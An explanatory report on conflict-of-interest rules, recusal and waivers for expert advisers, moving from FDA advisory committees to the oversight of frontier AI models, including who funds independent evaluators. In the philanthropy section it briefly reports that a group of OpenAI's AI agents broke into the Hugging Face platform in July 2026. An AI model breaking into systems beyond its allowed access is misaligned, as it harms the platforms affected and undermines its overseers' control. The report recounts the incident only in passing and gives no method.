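# Recusal and Waivers for Experts with Industry Ties, from Drug Panels to Frontier AI Oversight

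## What is a conflict of interest, and why does it collide with the need for expertise?

Recusal and waivers are two ways for a public body to deal with an expert who has ties to a company it is reviewing. Recusal excludes the expert from a particular decision or meeting, either by the expert's choice or by order. A waiver is a written decision that lets a named person take part in a particular matter despite a financial conflict. Regulators of drugs and medical devices have had to choose between the two for decades. The same choice now faces AI oversight bodies, the national and international institutions that assess frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) or advise those who regulate them. Many of the people who understand these models have worked for or taken money from their developers, or hold shares in them. The best-studied case is the US Food and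 Drug Administration (FDA), which puts questions about medical products to advisory committees of outside experts. The committees make recommendations and often vote, but the agency decides.

### Conflict and bias

*Conflicted scientists* (McComas, Tuite and Sherman, 2005) applies the philosopher Michael Davis's two-part definition of conflict of interest to government advisers. A person has a conflict when she is in a relationship that requires her to use her judgement on someone else's behalf, and she has a special interest that tends to interfere with the proper use of that judgement. An interest here is any influence, loyalty, concern or emotion that makes her judgement less reliable than it would normally be. Someone who owns shares in an AI company but makes no judgements for anyone else has an interest but no conflict. She has a conflict as soon as a government asks her to help review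 that company's model.

A conflict of interest tends to bias judgement, but it does not always do so. McComas and colleagues compare a conflict to an inherited gene that makes a person more susceptible to a condition, which may never appear. Bias is the condition itself, an actual lean in judgement, and either can exist without the other. Suppose two people sit on a panel that must say whether a new model is safe to release. One has a conflict because she owns shares in the developer, but she judges fairly. She finds the test results alarming and votes against release, at a cost to her own savings. Her colleague has no ties to the industry, but he is biased because the company's presenter charms him into forgiving gaps in the data that he would have attacked in a duller talk.

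Conflict-of-interest rules are based on a person's situation rather than their character, even though bias does the damage. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, explains why. Outsiders can rarely establish a person's motives, and people competent to check a decision may be able to do so only after the harm is done. Many decisions are also close calls with plausible arguments for each option, so the stated reasoning may not reveal a bias. The US Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), the federal rule on impartiality, makes an official's reputation for honesty irrelevant.

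People with a conflict of interest cannot simply correct for it themselves. *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"* imagines a researcher who judges grant proposals that compete with his own. He may score his rivals too low, or try so hard to be fair that he scores them too high, and he cannot know which he is doing. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) argues that a true conflict pushes in a consistent direction, citing industry-funded research, which favors the sponsor's product even when the methods are sound. The two claims seem opposed but are compatible, because a bias can be clear across hundreds of studies while it remains uncertain which way one panel member will err.

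Conflicts also vary in severity. The National Academies rate them by how likely the interest is to sway the decision and how much harm would follow if it did. Influence is more likely when the stake is larger, the relationship is longer or closer, or the person has more discretion. The potential harm grows with the reach of the decision and shrinks if someone independent reviews it. The same shareholding is therefore a worse problem on a panel whose decision nobody checks than on one whose advice an agency will review.

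### The ties an AI expert may have

An expert's ties to a developer can range from a salary to an opinion. Conflict rules focus on financial ties, and the National Academies acknowledge that this is partly for convenience. Money is easier to measure than friendship or ambition, and so easier to regulate fairly, but it is not necessarily more corrupting.

| Tie to a developer | Financial? | What complicates it |
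| --- | --- | --- |
| Current job | Yes | The employee's prospects depend on the company as well as the pay |
| Shares or options | Yes | US rules count a mere right to buy stock as a financial interest |
| Consulting fees | Yes | A contract over several years weighs more than one paid talk |
| Research grant | Yes | The concern is smaller if a university receives and oversees the money |
| Free computing or model access | Yes, in kind | No cash changes hands |
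| Spouse's job | Sometimes | It depends on whether the decision affects the spouse's pay or shares |
| Past job | Not in itself | Former staff may still hold shares |
| Public commitment to a view | No | Scholars dispute whether it is a conflict at all |

Free access to models is the industry tie most specific to AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, accepts no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" (free use of their models) for its evaluations, research and engineering. An evaluator that lost such access would have to raise money to pay for it or do less work, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies, though this is not evidence that any evaluator has softened a finding.

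A spouse's job can create a financial conflict of interest or only raise a question of impartiality. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the example of an FDA employee whose spouse takes a salaried job at a company seeking approval for an artificial limb. The spouse owns no stock, and the approval will not affect the salary or the job, so the rule on financial conflicts does not apply. The relationship still raises a question of impartiality, which the employee must settle with the agency before taking part. The case would be different if an AI developer paid an official's spouse partly in shares, because US law treats a spouse's financial interests as the official's own.

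The impartiality rule covers jobs held within the past year. In its example, someone has just left a brokerage house to join the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. Even if that person has cut all financial ties to the firm, the agency may be unable to justify assigning them to an insider-trading investigation of the firm, but it might let them work on one of the firm's routine filings.

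Experts on conflicts of interest disagree about whether opinions count as conflicts. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (Bauer, Orchard and colleagues, 2025) found that 96% of 206 articles counted non-financial interests, including strong convictions, as conflicts. That figure is a tally of opinion, and nearly half of the articles were editorials, letters and similar pieces. Bero and Grundy describe a 2005 Scottish tobacco case in which the judge thought the tobacco company's well-paid experts were less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had spent their careers on the subject. Bero and Grundy think this is backwards. A scientist can sell shares but cannot give up her training or convictions, and if holding a view disqualifies people, those who call themselves neutral gain a privileged position they have not earned. The federal impartiality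 rule is closer to their view, since it does not treat a person's political, religious or moral views as grounds for staying out of a matter.

Excluding experts for their opinions can favour industry. In February 2009 an FDA panel met to consider prasugrel, a blood thinner made by Eli Lilly. Days earlier the company had told the agency that one member, the cardiologist Sanjay Kaul, had an "intellectual bias" against the drug, whose trials he had criticised. Perrone (2009), in *FDA Admits Error In Barring Doctor From Panel*, reported that junior officials decided there was no time to assess the complaint and dropped him. The panel then backed the drug 9–0. The agency later ruled that Kaul had no unreasonable bias and that excluding him had been a mistake. Bero and Grundy cite an analysis of FDA recusals for "intellectual conflicts" in which every case led to a decision favouring industry and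 no expert had lost a place for supporting a product. One likely reason is that companies have a stronger motive to complain about their critics than most people have to complain about their supporters. This is a good argument for asking members of an AI panel to declare their public positions and for balancing those positions across the panel, rather than treating them as financial conflicts.

### Recusal, divestiture and waiver

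According to Davis's *Commentary on "Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board"*, a person with an actual conflict of interest has three options: give up the interest, withdraw from the matter, or get the informed consent of whoever relies on their judgement. In government ethics, these correspond to divestiture, recusal and, roughly, waiver.

Divestiture means selling or giving up a financial interest so that the conflict ends. A public example in AI policy came in 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor eventually vetoed. Fortune (2024) reported that critics accused the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks of a conflict because he had invested in Gray Swan, a company whose tools help audit AI models, and the bill would have required companies to use such tools. Gray Swan replied that it was not a compliance auditor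 and that its business did not depend on the bill, but announced that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. He stayed on as an unpaid adviser, so he kept a relationship with the company after giving up his financial interest, which is about as much as divestiture can usually achieve.

US federal rules in the eCFR require officials to recuse themselves from any "particular matter" that will have a direct and predictable effect on their financial interests, unless they sell the interest or an exemption or waiver applies. A particular matter focuses on specific parties or an identifiable class of them. A review of one developer's model would clearly qualify, and a safety rule for frontier developers alone probably would too, but a broad policy on automation across the economy would not.

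The test for a waiver depends on who needs it. For an ordinary official, the agency must find that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the person's work. For a member of an advisory committee, it must certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential for a conflict. Under this second test, a great enough need for someone's expertise can justify a conflict that would otherwise rule them out. But agencies generally consider an individual waiver only when neither recusal nor divestiture is a reasonable option, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Resolving Conflicts of Interest*. Davis's idea of consent fits a waiver imperfectly, because the official who signs it consents on behalf of the public, and the public may not agree.

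A separate permission, the appearance authorization, covers relationships that involve no disqualifying financial interest but could make a reasonable person doubt the official's impartiality, such as ties to last year's employer or to a company that pays the official's spouse a salary. In deciding whether to grant it, the agency weighs its interest in having the official take part against the doubt that participation would raise.

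US conflict-of-interest rules count giving advice or a recommendation as taking part, so they cover members of an advisory committee even though the agency makes the final decision. A conflict can do more damage in a body that makes the decision itself, because no one else weighs its members' views first. The FDA usually follows its panels but doesn't have to, and it can discount the views of a member whose ties it knows about.

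### The shared pool dilemma

Davis observes that a professional can fail in competence, by not knowing what the job requires, or in independence, by facing pressures that make a competent person less reliable. Guarding against one failure can cause the other. McComas and colleagues call the underlying problem the shared pool dilemma, in which regulators want the same experts that the regulated industry hires. Companies seek out the best-qualified scientists as consultants and speakers. Some people who know a product best make it or use it for a living, and that financial interest is why owners of blood banks generally do not sit on the FDA's blood products committee. Others work at universities that take industry money.

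The dilemma rests on two assumptions, and McComas and colleagues doubt both to some degree. The first is that only a finite number of qualified people exists for any topic. But universities train new experts every year, and new methods make old knowledge obsolete. Federal agencies also have no set standard of expertise, so they have some freedom to look beyond the usual names. Still, a panel has to meet on a given date with whoever is qualified by then, and scientists usually reach expert standing after long careers in which they also pick up grants and consulting work. Bauer and colleagues likewise found that the people with the fewest non-financial interests are also likely to know the least about the subject. How far the first assumption holds for frontier AI depends on how many capable people work outside the developers.

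The second assumption is that people with conflicts will act on them. A conflict is by definition only a tendency, and McComas and colleagues suggest that a sense of public service may weaken it. But an agency cannot tell in advance which members will resist, and it has a reputation to protect. It therefore screens more strictly than the actual risk of bias might require, and each exclusion shrinks the pool of experts.

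McComas and colleagues surveyed members at 11 FDA advisory committee meetings between February and July 2003, with the cooperation of the commissioner's office. The survey was anonymous, and 92 of the 139 members replied. They were generally satisfied, giving average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 of 6.1 for the impartiality of the process, 6.1 for the fairness of the conflict-of-interest procedures to the public, and 6.0 for their fairness to members. Members who had attended more meetings thought the procedures were less fair to members.

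The complaints appeared in written comments, which 50 of the 92 members supplied. Some wrote that people with conflicts occasionally got past the screening, but many seemed more troubled by colleagues who lacked relevant expertise than by those with minor conflicts. "The FDA prefers ignorance to perceived conflicts," one wrote. Another had attended meetings where the person who knew most was not allowed to vote.

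This evidence is only suggestive. The questionnaire never asked members to rank the two worries, so the share who felt this way is unknown. The sample was not a statistical one, and people who have given their time to a committee have a reason to think well of it and perhaps to resent its paperwork. But an Institute of Medicine committee that met the FDA's commissioner in December 1991 was already concerned that the agency's conflict system might be depriving it of essential expertise without doing much to protect its integrity.

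### Two possible errors

An oversight body can go wrong by keeping an expert who distorts the decision, or by losing one who would have corrected it. Critics accused the FDA of both over a December 2011 meeting, when a panel weighed the risks of a group of contraceptives that included Bayer's Yaz and Yasmin. *FDA Responds to Conflict of Interest Uproar* (Gaffney, 2012) cites a Wall Street Journal report that three members had conflicts the public never heard about. Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen, who had criticised the products beforehand, could sit only as a non-voting member because of an "intellectual conflict of interest". The panel voted 15 to 11 that the benefits outweighed the risks. The FDA answered that it had reviewed the members' finances and found nothing that would have barred them.

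Three votes the other way would have reversed that result, so the choice of who sat and who voted could have mattered. It is much harder to say whether it did, especially when the possible error is leaving out a needed expert rather than keeping a conflicted one. A journalist can compare a conflicted member's payments with that member's vote, but there is no vote to examine when an expert never attends. An agency worried about scandal therefore has good reason to prefer losing the expert, since nobody is likely to notice that mistake.

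## How scarce are frontier AI experts without industry ties?

An oversight body loses little by excluding a conflicted expert if someone equally capable, with no ties to a developer, can take the seat. Advocates of waivers in AI usually assume that hardly any such people exist. Whether they are right depends on what the expert must be able to do and what counts as a tie. The required skills alone can change the answer enormously. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites estimates of the number of people relevant to frontier development that range from thousands, counting technical staff at frontier AI companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and the employees of AI chip companies. The paper favours a figure in the thousands or tens of thousands.

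### Where AI researchers work

The best evidence for scarcity comes from employment records. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links publication records to US Census Bureau data on jobs and pay to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. By 2019, 68% of them worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) documented industry's growing dominance of AI research, but the Census data also show what researchers earned and where they went after they stopped publishing.

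In 2001, the top 1% of AI researchers earned about $595,000 a year in industry and $301,000 at universities. By 2021, the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, all in 2015 dollars. The industry figures include vested shares and exercised stock options but exclude unexercised options and capital gains, so the real gap is probably wider. A public body that hires full-time staff at close to university pay is asking its strongest candidates to give up most of their income. A part-time seat on an advisory committee requires a much smaller financial sacrifice, but members who stay in their industry jobs still have a conflict of interest.

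The share of university AI researchers who moved to industry each year also rose, from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. Among those under 40, it reached 6.6% in 2021. About 70% of those who moved were still in industry up to five years later. If those rates held, roughly one in eight university members, and nearly one in four of those under 40, would leave for industry during a four-year panel term, so an expert appointed with no ties may well have some by the end of it.

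Researchers who move to companies also become harder to find because they publish less. Akcigit and colleagues compared them with researchers who moved between universities, which helps to separate the effect of joining a company from that of changing jobs. Three years after the move, those in industry were writing about 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison group would suggest, and obtaining more than six times as many patents. An agency that searches recent publications for experts will miss many of them, and the academics it does find have fewer papers from which to learn what the companies are doing.

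The 68% doesn't measure conflicts of interest, because "industry" in these data means any employer other than a college or university, including banks, manufacturers and hospitals. Researchers over 45 who left academia tended to go into health care, and someone who builds image-recognition software for a hospital may have no stake in any frontier developer. The AI researchers in the data also include anyone who publishes mostly in AI or in neighbouring subjects such as data science and mathematical optimization, and the data stop in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released.

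A university post does not guarantee independence. Between 2017 and 2021, 11.5% of academic AI researchers held more than one job, up from 9.9% in the years before, and second jobs in industry supplied 7.6% of academics' earnings, up from 6.3%. The records behind these figures omit consulting fees, which US companies report on a different tax form. Consulting is one of the easiest ways for a professor to work for a developer, so the true figures must be higher.

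### What counts of papers leave out

Taken at face value, counts of papers suggest a much larger independent pool. Akcigit and colleagues put industry's share of AI papers at 32%. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of papers at top AI conferences with Big Tech funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

But these figures can miss an expert's industry ties. The funding figure covers only the funding acknowledged in each paper, so a professor who left Google last year, owns shares in it and runs experiments on free computing credits could write a paper that counts as having no Big Tech money. Authorship figures record where people worked when they published, not where they worked before. In machine learning, 53% of the conference papers counted as having no funding, although somebody must have paid for most of those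 researchers' time. The dip after 2020 may only mean that companies have begun to publish less at conferences, a possibility the study raises.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla searched the public CVs of 267 tenure-track computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for money from 14 large technology companies. They could determine whether a professor had such a tie for only a little over half of the group. The low end of each range in the table assumes that none of the remaining professors had a tie, and the high end assumes that all did.

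| Professors | What counts as a tie | Share with a tie, where known | Possible range for the whole group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 267 | A company grant or award to the professor | 52% | 29–73% |
| All 267 | Any grant, student funding or job, at any time | 84% | 47–91% |
| 49 who had published on AI ethics | A company grant or award to the professor | 58% | 39–71% |
| 49 who had published on AI ethics | Any grant, student funding or job, at any time | 97% | 65–98% |

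These numbers are old, and they describe four elite departments that attract more company money than most. The list of companies also includes Uber, Intel and Samsung, which are not frontier developers. Most importantly, the broad definition includes even internships from decades ago, whereas the US impartiality rule covers past jobs only from the last year. An agency applying that rule would exclude far fewer than 84% of these professors. Either 9% or 84% can fairly be cited as the extent of industry's involvement in academic AI, but neither figure is much use for deciding who can sit on a panel.

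A field-wide average could also understate how common industry ties are among frontier AI experts, because most conference papers have little to do with training or testing the largest models. Even if nine-tenths of those papers' authors had no ties, nearly all of the few hundred or few thousand people with direct experience of frontier models could still have them.

### People who have trained frontier models

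*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. It also cites the head of one lab, who would trust "sub-150" people to develop a frontier model. The second figure is one executive's impression, and executives who compete for staff may set a high standard, but the two figures show how much smaller the pool becomes as the required skill gets more specific.

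Outsiders can't easily get experience training frontier models. The cost of developing the leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. Companies also have in-house systems that are more capable than any they release. Someone who has trained a frontier model has therefore almost certainly worked for a developer, so the claim that every qualified person has a tie is close to true by definition for this kind of expertise. A past job is, however, a much weaker tie than a current one.

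Many of the questions that come before an oversight body don't require experience building large AI models. A statistician can judge whether a test included enough trials to support its conclusion, and a biologist can judge whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work. Other questions need someone who can run experiments on models, even if they have never built a large one, and such people may be less scarce than they seem.

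In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) searched IT consultancies for frontier AI experts without industry ties. They scored the LinkedIn profiles of staff at 403 firms with about 3.27 million employees in total, and estimated that 1,121 had strong technical skills in machine-learning research, with an 80% confidence interval of 252 to 3,165. The interval is wide because the method wrongly flagged about 7% of people who lacked the skills in validation. Across the whole workforce, that would produce some 240,000 false positives, so the estimate depends heavily on the statistical correction. When the researchers tried the method on Anthropic, it found nine research staff among 2,000 employees, a result they call implausibly low.

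In their second, more direct test, eight organisations spent three days adding a technique for making a model forget selected data to an existing codebase. Five earned at least a conditional recommendation for AI safety work, and three of those scored above 90%. Even the good ones wanted an outside senior researcher to decide the purpose of the work. This suggests their staff could check a developer's test results for a panel, but a panel member needs more than that skill when the dispute is about which tests matter. Consultancies can also have industry ties. A firm that builds products for its clients on a developer's models has a commercial relationship with that developer, even if its staff own no shares in it.

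### People who test frontier models, and who pays them

The people who already test frontier models from outside are probably the closest match to what an oversight body needs. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute was much larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart had far fewer resources.

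Most of these people don't work for a developer, but developers take part in evaluations voluntarily and have a large say in the terms. Evaluators therefore have more to lose than free tokens, and *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a damaging finding could keep them from getting access to the next model. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), outside evaluators were still working under developers' terms in November, despite commitments in September to embed evaluators in the labs. Embedding should teach evaluators a great deal about frontier models, but it will also put them in daily contact with the people whose work they judge.

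No one seems to have counted how many individual AI safety researchers or evaluators have industry ties. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, comes closest. It traced who ran each evaluation cited in 75 system cards (the reports that developers publish about new models) and who funded those evaluators. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The rest came from a small number of outside organisations that recur across developers, and some developers fund organisations that help evaluate their models. The study relied on what funders and evaluators disclose, so it may have missed some of this funding.

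Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, publishes a list of its clients. In 2025 it did model evaluations for xAI, and in 2024 it ran a small pilot for a new benchmark with Anthropic. The list also includes the UK government and METR. If an oversight body disqualified experts over any recent fee from a developer, Epoch's staff might have to sit out a review of xAI's next model because they had been paid to test an earlier one, even though that work gave them the experience that makes them worth inviting.

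Philanthropy is the main alternative to company money, but it also has ties to the industry. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR to analyse the breach. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood, a non-profit, had received a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient also paid for the consultancy study. Most of the money it has given away so far came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune comes from Facebook, now part of Meta, which trains its own AI models. The next wave of donations is likely to come from Anthropic and OpenAI shareholders once those companies go public.

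TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that the budget for scrutinising AI will rise and fall with the value of the companies being scrutinised. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that his organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He also said that government AI institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that philanthropy can develop experts whom regulators may later hire.

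A grant from a foundation whose funders hold Anthropic shares would not usually call for recusal, because a grantee's salary would rarely depend on the outcome of one model review in the direct and predictable way that US rules on financial conflicts require. The direction of any influence is also hard to predict, since the grantee could have as much reason to be hard on OpenAI as to be gentle with Anthropic. The bigger worry is the pool of experts as a whole. If a handful of donors with similar holdings pay for most independent evaluation, replacing one grantee with another does little to make a panel more independent.

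### Ties that nobody declares

All of these estimates miss undisclosed ties. The best recent measure of how common such ties are comes from a neighbouring field. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) covered 295 articles about social media in top journals. It used public data to check whether the articles' 1,210 authors had taken funding from, written papers with or worked for any of four companies in the preceding three to five years. Half of the articles had a tie that should have been disclosed, and most of the ties were not. A report in the journal Science, quoted in UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026), put the share of studies with undisclosed ties at nearly one-third. Undisclosed ties were also common among the reviewers and editors who handled the manuscripts.

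Some of this should carry over to AI. The same researchers had argued a few months earlier that technology companies control both the data and much of the funding that outside scientists need. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) extended that concern to AI, where evaluators depend on developers in much the same way. But the one-third figure should not carry over, because it counts past co-authorship with a company's employees, which is not a financial interest under US rules. It also measures what people volunteer to a journal, while an oversight body can demand a full financial statement before anyone takes a seat. And because so many AI researchers work for companies outright, their most important tie is often already listed on the paper as their affiliation.

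*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines an article by 17 authors that called for AI policy to rest on scientific evidence. Five of them had company affiliations that the article did not mention, including a vice president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms. A note was later added to the article saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Casper and colleagues chose this case to make an argument, so it doesn't show how common such omissions are, but it does show that prominent experts can leave out ties a policymaker would want to know about.

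In the social media study, industry ties came from a select group of scientists with long-lasting company relationships rather than from broad engagement across the field, which is encouraging for anyone trying to fill a panel. Industry-linked papers also drew more attention from other academics, policymakers and the news. If AI research follows the same pattern, an agency that invites the best-known names will end up with an unusually conflicted list and wrongly conclude that everyone has ties.

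### Illustration: filtering a pool of 1,000 people

Suppose an agency starts with 1,000 AI researchers. It first removes those who lack the necessary skill, then those who work for a developer, those who own shares in one, those who rely on one for grants or free model access, and finally those who can't attend. The three columns represent three kinds of expertise. Each percentage is the share of people still in the pool who pass that filter, and all of the percentages are assumptions chosen for illustration.

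| Filter | Can judge a test's design | Has tested frontier models | Has trained frontier models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the skill | 500 (50%) | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |
| No current job at a developer | 450 (90%) | 50 (50%) | 10 (20%) |
| No shares in a developer | 360 (80%) | 40 (80%) | 4 (40%) |
| No grants or free model access | 270 (75%) | 10 (25%) | 3 (75%) |
| Available to serve | 54 (20%) | 2 (20%) | 0.6 (20%) |

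A better measure of how much a filter matters is how many people would be left at the end if the agency dropped it and the other pass rates stayed the same. That number is the final count divided by the dropped filter's pass rate, whatever order the filters come in. Dropping a filter that only 20% of people pass would therefore leave five times as many candidates, even if that filter comes last and removes only a couple of people. Counting the people each filter removes is misleading because the early filters act on a larger pool.

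In the first column, availability narrows the pool the most. The agency would have 270 candidates instead of 54 if everyone were available, but only 100 if it ignored every financial tie. An agency in this position has little need for waivers and would do better to give people more notice or pay them more.

For people who have tested frontier models, the skill requirement rules out the most candidates, but an agency can't sensibly drop it. Among the rules on industry ties, those against grants and free model access reduce the pool most. If the agency asked people to disclose these ties instead of excluding them, it would have 8 candidates rather than 2. Dropping the rule against current employees instead would give it only 4.

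In the last column, the rule against current employees reduces the number of candidates more than either of the other two tie filters. Dropping it would raise the expected number from 0.6 to 3. Letting people keep their shares would raise it to 1.5. Persuading every shareholder to sell would have the same effect, which is a reason to try divestiture before a waiver. If the agency ignored all ties, it would have 10 candidates, nearly all of them on a developer's payroll or holding its shares.

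The result also depends on the size of the starting pool. If the pool were as large as the 42,000 researchers in the Census data, the same assumptions would leave about 25 people who had trained frontier models and about 84 who had tested them, all with no current ties and able to attend. That would be enough for a panel, but finding them would take a deliberate search, like the one the FDA once commissioned to see whether it could replace its conflicted advisers.

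## How does the FDA decide who is recused and who receives a waiver?

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, and it rechecks their members for conflicts of interest before every meeting. A cardiologist can therefore serve for years and miss only the meeting about a company whose shares she owns. The fullest public account of the process is *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

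### One meeting from start to finish

On January 10, 2025, the FDA's committee on anesthetics and painkillers met to consider an injection for leg pain caused by a herniated disc. The FDA center that regulates the product, in this case the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, starts preparing for such a meeting by choosing the topic and deciding what expertise the panel needs. Its staff invite the standing members, who serve terms of up to four years, and can add temporary members for a single meeting. The painkiller committee's charter provides for 11 core voting members, one of whom represents consumers. Most members are "special government employees", who work for the government for at most 130 days a year and are subject to federal conflict-of-interest laws while they do.

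Each member then fills in a confidential disclosure form. It asks about investments, jobs, consulting, contracts and grants related to the meeting's topic, and it also covers the finances of the member's spouse, dependent children and business partners. It asks about speaking, writing and expert witness work from the past 12 months. FDA officials told GAO that they rely on what members report and don't check other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant. A tie that a member forgets or hides will therefore probably go unnoticed unless a journalist finds it. Members do have a strong reason to be careful, because taking part despite a disqualifying financial interest is a crime.

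Staff in the FDA's ethics office read the forms. If they find a problem, they work with the drug center to decide whether to recuse the member or seek permission for the member to take part. If they want to keep the member, a separate office that oversees all of the agency's committees obtains the necessary reviews and approval. Some members recuse themselves before a decision is made. The FDA doesn't have to replace a recused member, so a recusal can leave the panel without the expertise the agency invited that person to provide.

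For the January meeting, one member disclosed shares worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in total in two companies that competed with the maker of the injection. The FDA granted a waiver and posted it 18 days before the meeting, on December 23. The law requires the agency to publish the type, nature and size of the interest, along with its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before a meeting. That gives the company and the public time to object while the agency can still reverse its decision.

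When the meeting opened, an official read out who had received a waiver and why. At the 16 other painkiller meetings in GAO's review, an official announced that no one had received one. The FDA publishes transcripts within 90 days, so the statement becomes part of the permanent record.

The public learns much less about appearance authorizations. FDA officials told GAO that federal ethics regulations generally prohibit them from publishing these authorizations. An outsider could learn that a member of the January panel owned shares in a competitor, but the FDA would not have disclosed that another member was allowed to take part despite a close relationship with the company under review.

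### The three legal tests

In its guidance on publishing waivers, the FDA uses "waiver" for decisions under either of two provisions in the federal conflict-of-interest statute. The FDA grants appearance authorizations under a separate regulation.

| Legal provision | Whom it can cover | What the agency must find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(1): waiver | Any federal official with a financial conflict, including a committee member | The interest is "not so substantial" that it would probably compromise the person's work for the government |
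| 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(3): waiver | A special government employee on a committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act | The need for the member's service outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest created by the financial interest |
| 5 C.F.R. 2635.502: appearance authorization | An official whose impartiality is open to question | The government's interest in having the person take part outweighs the risk that a reasonable observer would doubt the "integrity of the agency's programs and operations" |

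The Federal Advisory Committee Act is the law that requires outside advice to the government to be independent and open to public view.

The agency can't use the (b)(1) test to let someone take part if their stake is large enough to affect their work, however much it needs them. The (b)(3) test leaves far more to the agency's judgement, because it involves weighing the value of a person's knowledge against the danger of a bias that may never appear, and there is no common scale for comparing the two.

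In January 2025, the FDA used the language of (b)(1), finding that the member's shares were not so substantial as to be likely to affect the integrity of their service, although it also said that the member's expertise was necessary in the interest of public health. One of its reasons was that the two holdings together made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate, which means the member must have had at least $500,000 in such investments. The same shares would have been a much more serious conflict for someone with $60,000 in savings. Comparing holdings with a person's other investments is a reasonable way to measure temptation, but it means that two people with identical holdings can get different decisions.

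The waiver also shows that a financial conflict can work against the company under review. A rival's shares are more likely to gain if the FDA turns the new product down, so the January member's stake was, if anything, a reason to vote against it. An AI panel would face the same kind of conflict if someone with shares in Google helped review an OpenAI model. Former employees of AI developers would often find the (b)(1) test harder to pass, because their old employer's shares may make up most of their wealth.

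### One company or a whole industry

US law is stricter about a decision on one company than about a rule for a whole industry. An application to sell a single drug is a matter involving specific parties, while a standard for every clinical trial of one type of vaccine is a matter of general applicability. The conflict-of-interest statute covers both as "particular matters", but the regulations exempt more interests when the matter is general.

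An official may take part in a decision about a company without a waiver while owning up to $15,000 of its publicly traded shares. The limit is $25,000 in total for affected companies that are not parties to the decision. For an industry-wide rule, the limits are $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them combined. The January member needed a waiver for shares in two competitors that were not parties because those shares were worth more than $25,000. The same shares might not have needed one if the committee had been discussing a standard for all pain injections.

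The rules are even more lenient about employment. A special government employee on an advisory committee can usually advise on a general rule that affects their employer, provided it affects the employer only as one member of a class. In the regulation's example, a chemist at a drug company that is developing an AIDS vaccine may help recommend standards for AIDS vaccine trials, because those standards will apply to every company in the field. The exemption does not cover the chemist's shares in the employer. The appearance rule also applies mainly to matters involving specific parties, rather than general rules.

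The reason for this distinction is that a company gains less from a rule that also binds its rivals. That reasoning works for an industry with hundreds of companies, but only a handful of developers train frontier models. Suppose an AI committee is choosing the amount of computing power above which a model needs outside testing. The rule would be general in form, but the threshold might exempt one company and catch its closest competitor. An employee of either company could hardly claim to be affected only as part of a class. An AI oversight body that copied the American distinction would need to consider how many companies a rule affects and whether it affects them equally.

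### How Congress and the FDA changed the rules

The tests in section 208 apply across the federal government. Since 1997, Congress has also written special rules for the FDA, tightened them and then removed most of them.

The Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 barred members of drug panels from voting on a matter if they or their immediate family could gain financially from the advice. The FDA could waive the bar when a panel would otherwise lack "essential expertise", as long as it disclosed the conflict publicly. It could not grant a waiver to a member whose own scientific work the panel was reviewing. From November 2005, the agency also had to post information about its waivers online.

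Waivers and appearance authorizations were still common at that point. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2008) examined 83 meetings held in 2004 and 2006, with 1,218 participants. Of these participants, 200 (about 16%) took part under at least one waiver or appearance authorization, and 49 of the meetings included at least one such person. FDA staff and former committee members generally agreed that the shared pool dilemma made recruitment hard.

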